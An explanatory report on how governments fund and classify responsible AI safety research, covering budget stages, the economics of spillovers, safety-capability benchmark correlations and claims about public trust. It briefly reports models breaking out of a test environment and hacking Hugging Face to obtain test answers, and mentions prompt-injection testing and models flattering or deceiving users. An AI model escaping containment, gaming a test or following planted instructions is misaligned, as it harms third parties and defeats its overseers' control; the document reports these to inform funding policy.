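# Public funding for responsible AI research: what governments commit and how they divide it between foundational and applied safety work

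## What is being funded, and what do "foundational" and "applied" mean?

Governments fund research into making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, reliable, secure, understandable, fair and respectful of privacy, which is usually called responsible AI research. The money reaches researchers through science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), defence agencies, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and national research plans. It pays for both "foundational" work, such as mathematics that may find no use for twenty years, and "applied" work, such as a two-week test of whether a particular chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen. Disputes about this funding are mostly about how much there should be and how funders should divide it between the two. Both disputes are hard to resolve without knowing what the terms cover and what the figures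 in press releases include.

### Responsible, trustworthy, safe, secure, aligned

*Responsible* is the broadest adjective funders use. A project to train racial or gender bias out of a model is responsible AI research, whether or not the bias could cause serious harm. *Trustworthy* covers nearly the same ground, but it describes the system rather than the purpose of the work. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists study of NSF grants, used this list as its main guide. One example of trustworthy AI research is finding out which features of a résumé lead a ranking algorithm to score it highly.

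AI *safety* research is the part of this work that aims to prevent serious harm, including harm from people who misuse a system. One example is developing training methods that keep a vision model from failing badly in conditions absent from its training data. *Security* research deals with adversaries who want to steal a model, corrupt its training data or take control of it. A researcher might plant hidden instructions on a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page will follow them. *Alignment* research examines whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend. For instance, researchers might test whether a model trained by rewarding the answers people like learns to tell them the truth or to flatter them.

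A model can have one of these properties without another. A model that gives a user the help they want with a nerve agent is aligned with that user but not safe. A model that is well protected against theft may still turn down job applicants for bad reasons.

Funders use these terms loosely. The Federation of American Scientists said that terms such as "safe AI" and "responsible AI" "are not precisely defined", even though US strategy documents rely on them. NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report*, from the programme that coordinates US federal computing research, lists "fundamental and responsible AI research", the ethical and social implications of AI, and safety and security as separate strategies. A grant to make neural networks more robust could fall under either responsible research or safety. The phrase "fundamental and responsible" also combines a kind of research with a purpose, as if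 they belonged on the same scale.

The boundary between safety research and other AI research is also unclear. When the Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of 500 NSF grants by hand, it put robustness and safety in a single category and had no separate one for alignment. A new method that beat a performance benchmark and was also easier to interpret was classified as capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more), with interpretability as a secondary aim. The Federation also classified computing clusters for universities as capabilities research, although safety researchers may use the same machines.

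### Basic research, applied research and experimental development

There is at least a standard for classifying kinds of research. In 1963 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to count research spending. The seventh edition of the resulting manual is the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), and statisticians well outside the OECD's membership now follow it.

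The OECD divides research and development (R&D) into three types:

- **Basic research** is experimental or theoretical work whose main purpose is new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular application or use in view.
- **Applied research** is also original investigation in search of new knowledge, but it has a specific, practical aim.
- **Experimental development** is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, and adds to them, in order to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

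The manual gives examples from computing. Work on the general properties of algorithms that handle large amounts of real-time data is basic research. A study of how and why spammers operate, aimed at reducing spam, is applied research. A start-up that takes researchers' code and works out the business case for a marketing product is doing experimental development.

The OECD classifies hard cases by the expected use of the results. It suggests asking how soon a project is likely to produce something people can apply, and how wide the range of possible applications is. The wider the range, the more fundamental the research. It recommends asking this project by project, since the same staff in the same laboratory may do all three types. It also acknowledges that some projects, such as the search for a treatment during an epidemic, can be basic and applied at once.

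In discussions of AI, "foundational" research roughly means what the OECD calls basic research. "Applied" is used more loosely, covering applied research, experimental development and a good deal of work that the OECD would not count as research at all. The OECD counts work as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A routine autopsy is medical care rather than R&D, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment qualifies. In public testing laboratories, the hours staff spend devising new or much better test methods count, but standard testing, benchmarking and the upkeep of national standards do not. In software, a new encryption technique counts, but a standard security check does not. This distinction matters more for AI safety than for a field such as particle physics, because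 much of what governments call AI safety work is testing.

### Stokes's objection

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes attacked the idea that basic and applied research are opposites. His shorter *Completing the Bush Model* traces that idea to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research and set out a plan for peacetime science in 1945. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, but that it still sets the pace of technological improvement. The first claim led people to picture research as a line with "basic" at one end and "applied" at the other, and the second led them to picture a pipeline that turns discoveries into products. Stokes thought the doctrine caught on partly because it was useful to scientists, who wanted to keep government money after the war but shed government control.

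Louis Pasteur is hard to place on a line from basic to applied research. He wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he also wanted to solve practical problems such as anthrax in sheep, spoiled milk and wine, and rabies in people. He belongs at both ends of the line, because placing him in the middle would imply that he was only partly committed to each aim.

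So Stokes replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions. He asked whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. The answers divide research into four quadrants. Niels Bohr's search for a model of the atom sought fundamental understanding without a use in mind. Pasteur's work had both aims, and Stokes called this use-inspired basic research. Thomas Edison's work had a use in mind but did not seek fundamental understanding. He once noticed a strange electrical effect around a heated filament, wrote it down, and went back to making light bulbs, though studying it further might have led him to the electron.

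The bottom-left cell has no name, but some research does fit there. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's example, the survey of species and markings that went into a field guide to North American birds. Klahr mainly criticizes readers who treat Pasteur's cell as where all research should be. Stokes never ranked the cells, so the table alone is not enough to decide which kind of research deserves more money.

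The OECD already had a partial answer to the Pasteur problem. It splits basic research into "pure", which scientists do only to advance knowledge, and "oriented", which they expect to help with recognised problems, present or future. Its example of oriented research is work on energy saving with no specific use in view. Pasteur's work could count as oriented basic research, but a table that reports only the three main types would not show the distinction.

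*RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology against dividing research into basic and applied, argues that Stokes did not go far enough, because his square still sorts work by what the researcher intended at the time and so misses what happens to it afterwards. The essay follows a family of Nobel Prizes from the transistor to optical fibre, in which inventions and discoveries kept leading to one another over half a century. This history seems right, but it is less useful to a funding agency, which has to choose before anyone knows where the work will lead. The applicant's purpose is one of the few things the agency can ask about.

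### Six projects under both schemes

Six kinds of project come up often in arguments about AI funding. The placements below are judgements and could change with a project's details.

| Project | Frascati Manual | Stokes's square |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about what a class of neural networks can learn | Basic research | Bohr: understanding only |
| Interpretability of a language model's internals | Basic research, "oriented" | Pasteur: understanding and use |
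| A new benchmark for dangerous biological knowledge | Applied research | Edison: use only |
| A test of one model before its release | Not R&D if the tests are standard; applied research if the testers devise new ones | Edison |
| A fairness audit of a hiring tool | Not R&D if the method is standard; applied research if the auditors devise a new one | Edison |
| A technical standard | Upkeep is not R&D; new measurement methods behind the standard are applied research | Edison |

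The proof falls in the same category under both schemes if the mathematician is only curious. If the aim is to certify real systems one day, the proof belongs in Pasteur's cell instead. The benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which testers score a model, also falls in the same category under both schemes if its builders only want a number that a regulator can use. If they also want to learn what separates reciting a laboratory protocol from being able to carry it out, their work belongs in Pasteur's cell.

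The OECD's three main types and Stokes's square classify interpretability research differently. Researchers in this area try to work out what the numbers inside a trained model represent and how it computes its answers. Many of them want to catch models that deceive their users, but they have no particular product in view. The OECD's types group them with the mathematician, while Stokes's square separates the two because these researchers have a use in mind. Interpretability also resembles one of Stokes's own examples, the work of Irving Langmuir, who won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of surfaces that nobody had seen until General Electric manufactured components that had them. Similarly, nobody could study the structures inside a language model until engineers had built it.

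The schemes also differ on the last three rows, for another reason. Stokes classifies work only by its purpose, so a practical job with no theoretical aim falls in Edison's quadrant however routine it is. The OECD first requires the work to be novel. If a government tester spends Monday running last year's tests on a new model and Tuesday inventing a better test, only Tuesday's work counts as R&D under the OECD manual, though both days will probably appear in the institute's budget as AI safety work.

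### From announcement to spending

Money for any kind of project goes through several stages. Typically, a minister announces a programme, the government puts a sum in its budget, and the legislature votes on it. The money then goes to an agency, which publishes a call for proposals, has experts review them, and makes awards. A university that wins an award hires people and spends the money over several years. A government institute that does its own research hires people directly, without a call or an award.

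The OECD counts seven stages on the budget side: early forecasts, ministries' preliminary requests, the proposal to parliament, the first vote, the final vote after any changes during the year, obligations (money that departments have committed), and expenditure. Figures from the stages up to the first vote show what a government intends to spend.

In the United States, an authorisation is different from an appropriation. An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme or agency, according to *Federal Budget* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office. It may include an "authorisation of appropriations", which permits Congress to provide money later, often up to a stated amount. An appropriation lets an agency commit money and draw on the Treasury. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury in any other way, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations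 Committee Authority, Process, and Impact*. GAO notes that no general rule requires Congress to authorise a sum before appropriating it.

Headlines often confuse money that is authorised with money that is actually provided. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, authorised billions of dollars, but HealthExec's *Mega dollars, major support forthcoming for AI R&D* noted that the act could not itself provide any of it. Since fiscal year 2023, Congress has mostly given NSF less than it had authorised (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A table in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* shows that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $3.8 billion in fiscal 2026 for NSF's technology and partnerships directorate alone. For the same year, the president requested $3.9 billion for the whole of NSF.

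That year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, shows how many true figures one budget can have. All of them cover the whole agency and every field of science, not just AI:

- The president requested $3.9 billion.
- The House committee approved $7.0 billion.
- The Senate committee, as Mark Skinner reported, advanced $9.0 billion.
- A stopgap law in November 2025 kept NSF at the previous year's rate until the end of January.
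- The final act provided $8.75 billion, according to Cummings (2026), in *NSF Lands $8.75B as Congress Rejects Trump's Proposed 57% Slash*, of which $7.18 billion was for research grants and related activities.

Agencies may have more than a year to commit the money Congress votes, so even the final figure doesn't show what researchers received that year. *National Science Foundation* (2026), part of the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027, requests $3.41 billion for NSF's research account, which the agency could commit until September 2028. The comparable figure for the previous year is the $7.18 billion, because the $8.75 billion also pays for things outside the research account.

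Adding figures from different stages of funding counts the same money more than once. Suppose a minister announces £100 million over five years for AI safety research. Parliament votes £20 million for the first year, the agency opens a call for £15 million and awards £12 million, and universities spend £4 million by the end of the year. Adding the figures in the press releases and accounts would give £151 million, even though each later figure is part of the original £100 million and only £4 million has paid for research.

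Money that passes between public bodies causes a similar error, because a ministry and the agency it funds may both report the same sum. The OECD's rule is to count each amount once, under the body that budgets it. A government institute with a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is contract work for outside clients, counts as 7 million. Large purchases also distort annual figures. A government that buys a supercomputer records most of the cost in a year or two, though researchers may use it for many more, so its spending appears to fall in the following years.

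Comparisons between countries have all these problems and one more, because some governments report what they authorised, some what they committed and some what they spent. The OECD lets each government choose, provided it is consistent. The OECD's budget statistics do not separate basic from applied research, and they sort spending by objectives such as health, energy and defence, with no objective for AI. Surveys of the universities and companies that do the research can separate the two, but their results come out later, and the field closest to AI in the OECD's classification is "computer and information sciences". Finding out how a government divides its AI safety money therefore means going through its programmes, and often the individual grants, one at a time.

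## Why should the public pay when AI companies already do safety research?

AI companies employ safety researchers, publish some of their findings and have commercial reasons to sell products that work. If they already do enough, governments that fund more are wasting money. The standard reply comes from the American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who asked around 1960 why businesses do too little research of any kind. Advocates of public funding for AI safety add that failures can hurt people outside the company and that someone other than the developer should check its findings. Some also say the research would make people trust AI, a separate claim with its own evidence.

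### The spillover argument

Nelson set out the argument in 1959, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, developed it. Reduced to its premises, it runs:

1. Research produces knowledge, which other people can reuse at little or no cost.
2. The firm that paid for the knowledge can charge only some of the people who benefit. The benefit to everyone else is a spillover.
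3. A firm decides whether to do research by comparing the cost with its own gain.
4. Firms therefore do less research than would be best for society, and the shortfall is greatest for basic research.

Arrow illustrates the second premise with a metal that elaborate tests show can resist high heat. A perfect patent system would charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. It would also charge any inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No real patent office could keep track of all these uses. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth before seeing it and needn't pay afterwards. Employees take it with them when they change jobs. Basic research suffers most because its results mainly help people do more research, and those uses are the hardest to foresee or charge for.

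Applied research also benefits firms that didn't pay for it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) points out that firms can free-ride on each other's improvements to products and processes. In AI, a paper on a better way to make models refuse dangerous requests helps every developer who reads it.

Suppose a new safety method would cost a firm 40 to develop and would be worth 100 to society, but the firm would receive only 20 of that. The firm wouldn't do the work because it would lose 20, even though society would gain a net 60. A grant of slightly more than 20 would make the work profitable for the firm, or the government could pay a university the full 40 and publish the result.

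The same numbers show how the argument can fail. If the firm's own share were 45, it would do the work anyway and the grant would be a gift. If the method had only a one-in-three chance of working, its expected value to society would be about 33, less than the cost, and nobody should pay for it. A funding agency knows none of these numbers for certain, and a company that applies for a grant has every reason to understate its own share. (How large a budget the argument could justify is a further question.)

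Letting the firm charge for its method only partly solves the problem. Arrow objected that any price above the cost of passing the knowledge on will lead some people to go without it. This is particularly bad for a safety method, because developers that decline to pay will release less safe models.

Arrow and Nelson both thought that risk further discourages firms from funding research. Nobody will insure a firm against failed research, because the insurance would weaken the firm's incentive to succeed. But a big company with many projects can act as its own insurer, and Nelson observed that companies with a wide range of products can use more of the unexpected results of basic research. This favours the largest AI developers, which have many products. Arrow also showed that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor selling to a competitive industry, because the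 monopolist already earns profits that the invention partly replaces. It isn't obvious whether this weaker incentive outweighs the advantages of size in an industry with a few big, fiercely competitive firms.

Nelson later doubted the framework, though not most of the conclusions. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that market failure alone is an incomplete explanation for public research. Universities have their own traditions and ways of advancing science, and they are more inclined than companies to publish everything. On this view, it matters who does the research and on what terms, as well as how much is done.

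The Cato Institute's *End government science funding* goes further, arguing that American income per head has grown by around 2% a year since 1820 and that the surge of federal science money after Sputnik did not change the trend. But a steady trend does not show what growth would have been without the money. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a reply to the sceptic Terence Kealey, points to medicine, where private companies develop almost all modern drugs but rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge. Sceptics have a stronger case when they question whether governments choose research projects well. Arrow himself reported the economist Charles Hitch's view that government allocation is too centralised and biased against risky projects, which firms already tend to avoid.

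### Harm to outsiders and checks by outsiders

Harm to outsiders would be an argument for public funding even if rivals could not copy a company's safety research. A developer whose model fails loses customers and reputation, but some of the damage may fall on people who never bought the product. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a test. Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containing its models. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a post by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the incident to call for federal research money.

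Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people. Buyers can sue a careless seller or stop buying from it, but other people can only sue. A very large accident could cause more damage than the company's assets would cover, making it what lawyers call "judgment-proof". Because the company cannot lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

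A developer that tests its own model isn't independent, because a finding that delays a release costs it money. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) note that outside evaluators need access to the platforms on which the leading models run, and that large companies have little incentive to help potential competitors. The association represents researchers who would receive much of the public funding, but that doesn't weaken the point about incentives.

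Public money doesn't guarantee independence, though. A government that wants its national companies to outcompete foreign rivals may not welcome bad news about them, and an evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access may soften its report to keep that access. Evaluators might need a legal right to access, which a research grant can't give them.

The arguments for public funding favour different kinds of work. Foundational research has the largest spillovers because its uses are the most scattered. The need for independence mainly supports funding applied work, such as testing a particular model. The risk of harm to outsiders supports funding either kind, as long as the work would prevent accidents whose damage the developer wouldn't pay for.

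### What companies and philanthropists already supply

Companies publish a lot of widely cited AI research, including work on safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared corporate and academic papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Companies had published 1,527 papers and academics 3,578, but the corporate papers had about 120,000 citations, an average of 78 each, while the academic papers had about 79,000, an average of 22 each. The companies' lead in total citations was larger still in work on safety and reliability. Citations measure attention rather than usefulness, however, and people may cite a company's paper because they use its model.

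Companies may also do more safety research than they publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of three leading developers, notes that publishing can help competitors and that researchers sometimes don't want to go through the process of writing a paper. Unpublished work may make one company's products safer, but it does little to make other companies' products safer.

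AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, gives some reasons a company might publish research despite the spillover argument. A firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and basic research can signal competence to a government buyer. Employees may also want to do it for their own reasons. So a firm gains more from research than sales, and the "20" in the example may be too low for some kinds of work.

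The theory roughly predicts that companies will pay to protect their models from theft and for research whose results customers notice, such as making a model state fewer falsehoods or an agent finish a task without deleting files. They have less reason to study harms to people who aren't customers, develop tests that might delay their own releases, or pursue understanding that may take twenty years to pay off. Taufer and colleagues list open foundational questions, including why large models generalise as they do and how to explain a model's decisions. The prediction is imperfect, since Anthropic publishes interpretability research that any rival can read.

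Comparing spending would be better than comparing papers, but there is no agreed total for what companies or philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025 or 2026. A company's figure would depend on whether it counted training a chatbot to follow instructions as safety work, and on how it divided the cost of chips that its safety and product teams share. ARI claims that only the federal government can pay for the research at the necessary scale. It describes philanthropic efforts as limited in funding, scope and breadth but gives no amount, so its claim isn't based on a comparison of spending.

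University groups that want to study the largest models are short of both people and machines, regardless of how much AI companies spend on safety. Taufer and colleagues cite a reported cost of more than $100 million to develop GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They also report that 71% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011.

### Does public money displace private money?

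If a government pays for research that a company would have done anyway, the company can cut its own budget and society gains nothing. Economists call this crowding out. The best evidence here comes from medicine. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and patents that private companies took out between 1980 and 2012.

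The NIH may put money into fields that are already promising, so a simple comparison of funding and patents would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the agency's funding rule. Committees score applications, and each institute funds them in order until its budget runs out, so applications just above the cut-off should be about as good as those just below it. The researchers looked at the 25 applications on each side and assumed that, by chance, half of a research area's applications in that band would be funded. They treated an area where more than half were funded as having received a windfall. They then counted later private patents in related subjects, whether or not those patents cited NIH-funded work.

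An extra $10 million in public grants, in 2010 dollars, led to 2.7 more private patents. If public money had completely displaced private effort, the figure would have been zero. At least half of the additional patents were spillovers, for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. The estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a 95% confidence interval would just include zero. A simpler analysis that did not rely on windfalls gave a statistically much stronger estimate of 3.6 patents, but it is more vulnerable to bias from funding going to research that already looked promising.

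ARI tells Congress that NIH funding raised patenting "without crowding out private investment". This goes further than the study by Azoulay and colleagues, which counted patents rather than company spending. They acknowledge that firms could have spent less and still patented more, for example because public research had shown them where to look.

Drug research also differs greatly from AI safety research. Drug companies depend on patents for their profits, so patents are a reasonable measure of their output, but a new way to detect deception in a model may never be patented. The supply of researchers is a bigger problem. If only a limited number of people can do the work, a new grant may simply move one of them from a company to a university. The total amount of research would then hardly change in the short run, though the researcher might publish more and be freer to criticise. Grants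 that train new researchers avoid some of this problem, but they take years to have an effect.

### Does safety research also advance capabilities?

Public money for safety could also improve the companies' products, as public money for AI research in general has done. Taufer and colleagues point out that the NSF supported Andrew Barto's early work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that all major AI systems now use it. This is a success for a science agency, but it would be a concern for a safety programme, because companies would have paid for some of the work themselves and because more capable systems can do more damage.

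Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most. That direction accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always ranks as safer, and −100% means the reverse.

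| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
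| Human jailbreaks | Resists hand-written attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could train a bigger model, watch those scores rise and announce progress on safety, which the paper's title calls "safetywashing". They warn that grant applicants are also tempted to present capabilities work as safety work.

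The study shows that more capable models get better scores on some safety tests, but not that safety research makes models more capable. Showing that would require applying a safety method to one model and measuring its safety and capability before and after. The study also left out transparency research, because that field had no well-established benchmarks, so its results don't cover interpretability.

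Later studies of newer models have found mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark, so researchers disagree about whether that test measures capability or alignment. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that among agents that operate computers, more capable models generally behaved more safely, especially proprietary ones, though capability alone did not make them robust.

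In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about all such numbers. They ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, the model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Overall accuracy on it correlated at 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the ability to recognise harmless records as harmless correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 with just the first nine models. Using a different metric or adding a dozen models could therefore change the conclusion.

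*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark based on human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on average for avoiding harm. Some safety properties evidently don't improve with the next model. Public funders have the most reason to pay for work on those properties, since companies will improve the others as they develop better products to sell. An agency could ask applicants to show how their method affects both capability and safety, at least where they have a model to test it on.

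### Liability, insurance, levies and regulation

Grants are only one way to correct the companies' incentives, and some of the others cost taxpayers much less. In the earlier example, a safety method costs 40 and is worth 100, but the firm's stake in it is only 20. If 60 of the 100 comes from preventing harm that the firm's own models would otherwise do to strangers, courts could raise that stake to 80 by making the firm pay for all such harm. The firm would then do the research without a grant, because its stake would exceed the cost.

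Liability works less well when victims can't prove which system hurt them or when the damages exceed the firm's assets. It also doesn't address spillovers. Suppose instead that the 100 in damages is spread evenly across five developers, so each would save 20 by using the method. None will pay 40 alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it.

Mandatory insurance could help with both problems. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes that the major developers buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. An insurer that covered all five developers would save the whole 100 in claims, so it could sensibly spend 40 on the research. Trout concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments require the cover, and that insurance can make buyers careless. An insurer would also have little reason to fund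 research on harms for which nobody can file a claim, or foundational work that might reduce claims decades from now.

Regulation can require developers to test their models and let outsiders repeat the tests. This creates a market for evaluation and may be the only reliable way to get access for independent testers. But regulators can demand only methods that exist, and requiring developers to prove their models safe would not produce a method for doing so. ARI notes that current interpretability techniques explain at best part of a model's behaviour, and that no defence reliably withstands attack.

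A levy is the closest substitute for a grant. If each of the five developers paid 8, the levy would cover the cost of 40 and leave each of them 12 better off, without drawing on general taxation. It could fund foundational research that liability, insurance and regulation would all tend to neglect. But if a board of developers chose the projects, it would probably prefer work that helps their products and be reluctant to fund their critics, so a levy meant to support independent research would need a public body to spend it.

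## Does funding this research make people trust AI?

Governments also defend this spending by saying that safety research will make people trust AI, and that people who trust AI will use it more. In July 2025 the UK launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. The UK government's press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* states, "Solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". Seven months later, in the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that alignment research tackles the trust barrier "head-on". Neither press release gives any evidence for these claims.

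Kraprayoon (2025) makes the same argument in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. The memo cites polling in which only 32% of Americans trust AI, and predicts that this low trust will slow the spread of valuable uses.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system does the task well enough that relying on it is sensible. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is.

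An AI system trained mostly on photographs of white patients may be less accurate at diagnosing a rash on dark skin, but a patient with dark skin may trust it anyway. Evidence from the United States suggests that many people would. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) told some respondents that a system's training data came disproportionately from people who were white, male and wealthy. Respondents were no less willing to choose that system than one whose training data they knew nothing about.

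People may also distrust an AI system that is trustworthy. For example, a patient might refuse a diagnosis from a system that outperforms specialists, perhaps after reading about chatbots that invent court cases. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that a system's actual trustworthiness is not enough to make people see it as trustworthy.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU's main AI law conflates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. A regulator might accept the risks of a fraud detector that is often wrong because it saves a lot of money, but the savings give the people it wrongly flags no reason to rely on it.

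### From the laboratory to the user

The argument that research raises adoption through trust has five steps:

1. Research produces methods for making AI systems safer or more reliable.
2. Developers adopt the methods.
3. The systems people use become more reliable.
4. People learn of this and trust the systems more.
5. Because they trust AI more, they use it more.

If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The early steps are far from certain. Kraprayoon describes leading AI systems as vulnerable to manipulation and prone to behaviour that researchers struggle to predict, and says progress on these problems is not keeping pace with AI development. Developers also choose which methods to use, and they have most reason to fix failures that customers notice.

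Many people distrust AI because chatbots tell them things that aren't true, and companies will work on that problem without public funding. That is a decent argument for spending public money on other failures, but it weakens the case that this spending will build trust. A publicly funded method for detecting deception inside a model could work perfectly without changing anything a user sees.

Research might still protect trust by preventing a disaster. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, cites the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, after which Germany announced that it would close all its nuclear plants. Research that prevented an AI accident with similar political effects would protect adoption even if the public never heard of the research. But this is an argument for preventing accidents, with lost adoption counted among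 the harms. It gives little support to the claim that the public's present distrust is a reason to fund alignment.

### What stops people from using AI?

There is more evidence on the last two steps. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed people in 47 countries. Respondents read a definition of AI and then answered questions about one randomly chosen topic: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

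That figure doesn't show whether distrust keeps anyone from using AI. Three British surveys are more useful here. Gilbert and Zandermann asked the public about barriers to using generative AI. For its official statistics, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) asked people who hadn't used it why. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* covered businesses.

| Survey | Respondents and dates | Question | Main result |
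|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Are you willing to trust AI systems? (paraphrased) | 46% willing |
| Gilbert and Zandermann | 3,727 UK adults, May to June 2025 | What are the barriers to using generative AI? (paraphrased) | Lack of trust in AI content came first, at 38% |
| DSIT, public | 30,698 UK adults, November 2025 to March 2026 | Why haven't you used generative AI? (paraphrased; only non-users who answered online) | 44% prefer to do things without AI; 33% worry about privacy or security; 31% worry about accuracy |
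| DSIT, businesses | 3,500 UK businesses with at least five employees, February to May 2025 | What prevents you from adopting AI? (paraphrased) | Lack of an identified need and limited skills came first |

Only Gilbert and Zandermann found lack of trust to be the most common answer, and they asked users as well as non-users. Younger people gave that answer more often than older people did, although they use generative AI far more. Many of them evidently use it despite distrusting it. When DSIT asked non-users, the most common answer was that they preferred to do things without AI. Some may prefer this partly because they distrust AI, so the results don't rule out the ministers' claim, but they give it little support.

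The business survey gives the claim less support. About half of the firms did not see AI as relevant to them. Of the firms that raised ethical concerns, 80% rated them a significant barrier. But most of the 100 businesses that DSIT's researchers interviewed at length said their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. DSIT also issued both press releases about the Alignment Project.

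All such figures depend on what respondents take "trust in AI" to mean. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that it "is not one thing" and varies with the system, the person and the context. The standard measures are also questionable. In *To trust or distrust AI*, Von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues (2025) gave the most widely used trust questionnaire to 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers did not fit the single scale that the questionnaire's designers had proposed. The gap between Kraprayoon's 32% and the 46% therefore doesn't show that Americans are less trusting of AI than everyone else.

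### Do approval and certification help?

Experiments can test step four more directly than polls, by changing what people know about a system and seeing whether their attitudes change. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit whose details the researchers had varied at random.

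Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines and devices regulator, raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 11 percentage points. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group, also added 11 points, while certification by a local hospital added 8. Having a clinician present added 18 points. Performance had the largest effect. People were 32.5 points more likely to choose a system that did better than a specialist than one that did worse than a general practitioner. Their ratings of how much they would trust the diagnosis followed a similar pattern.

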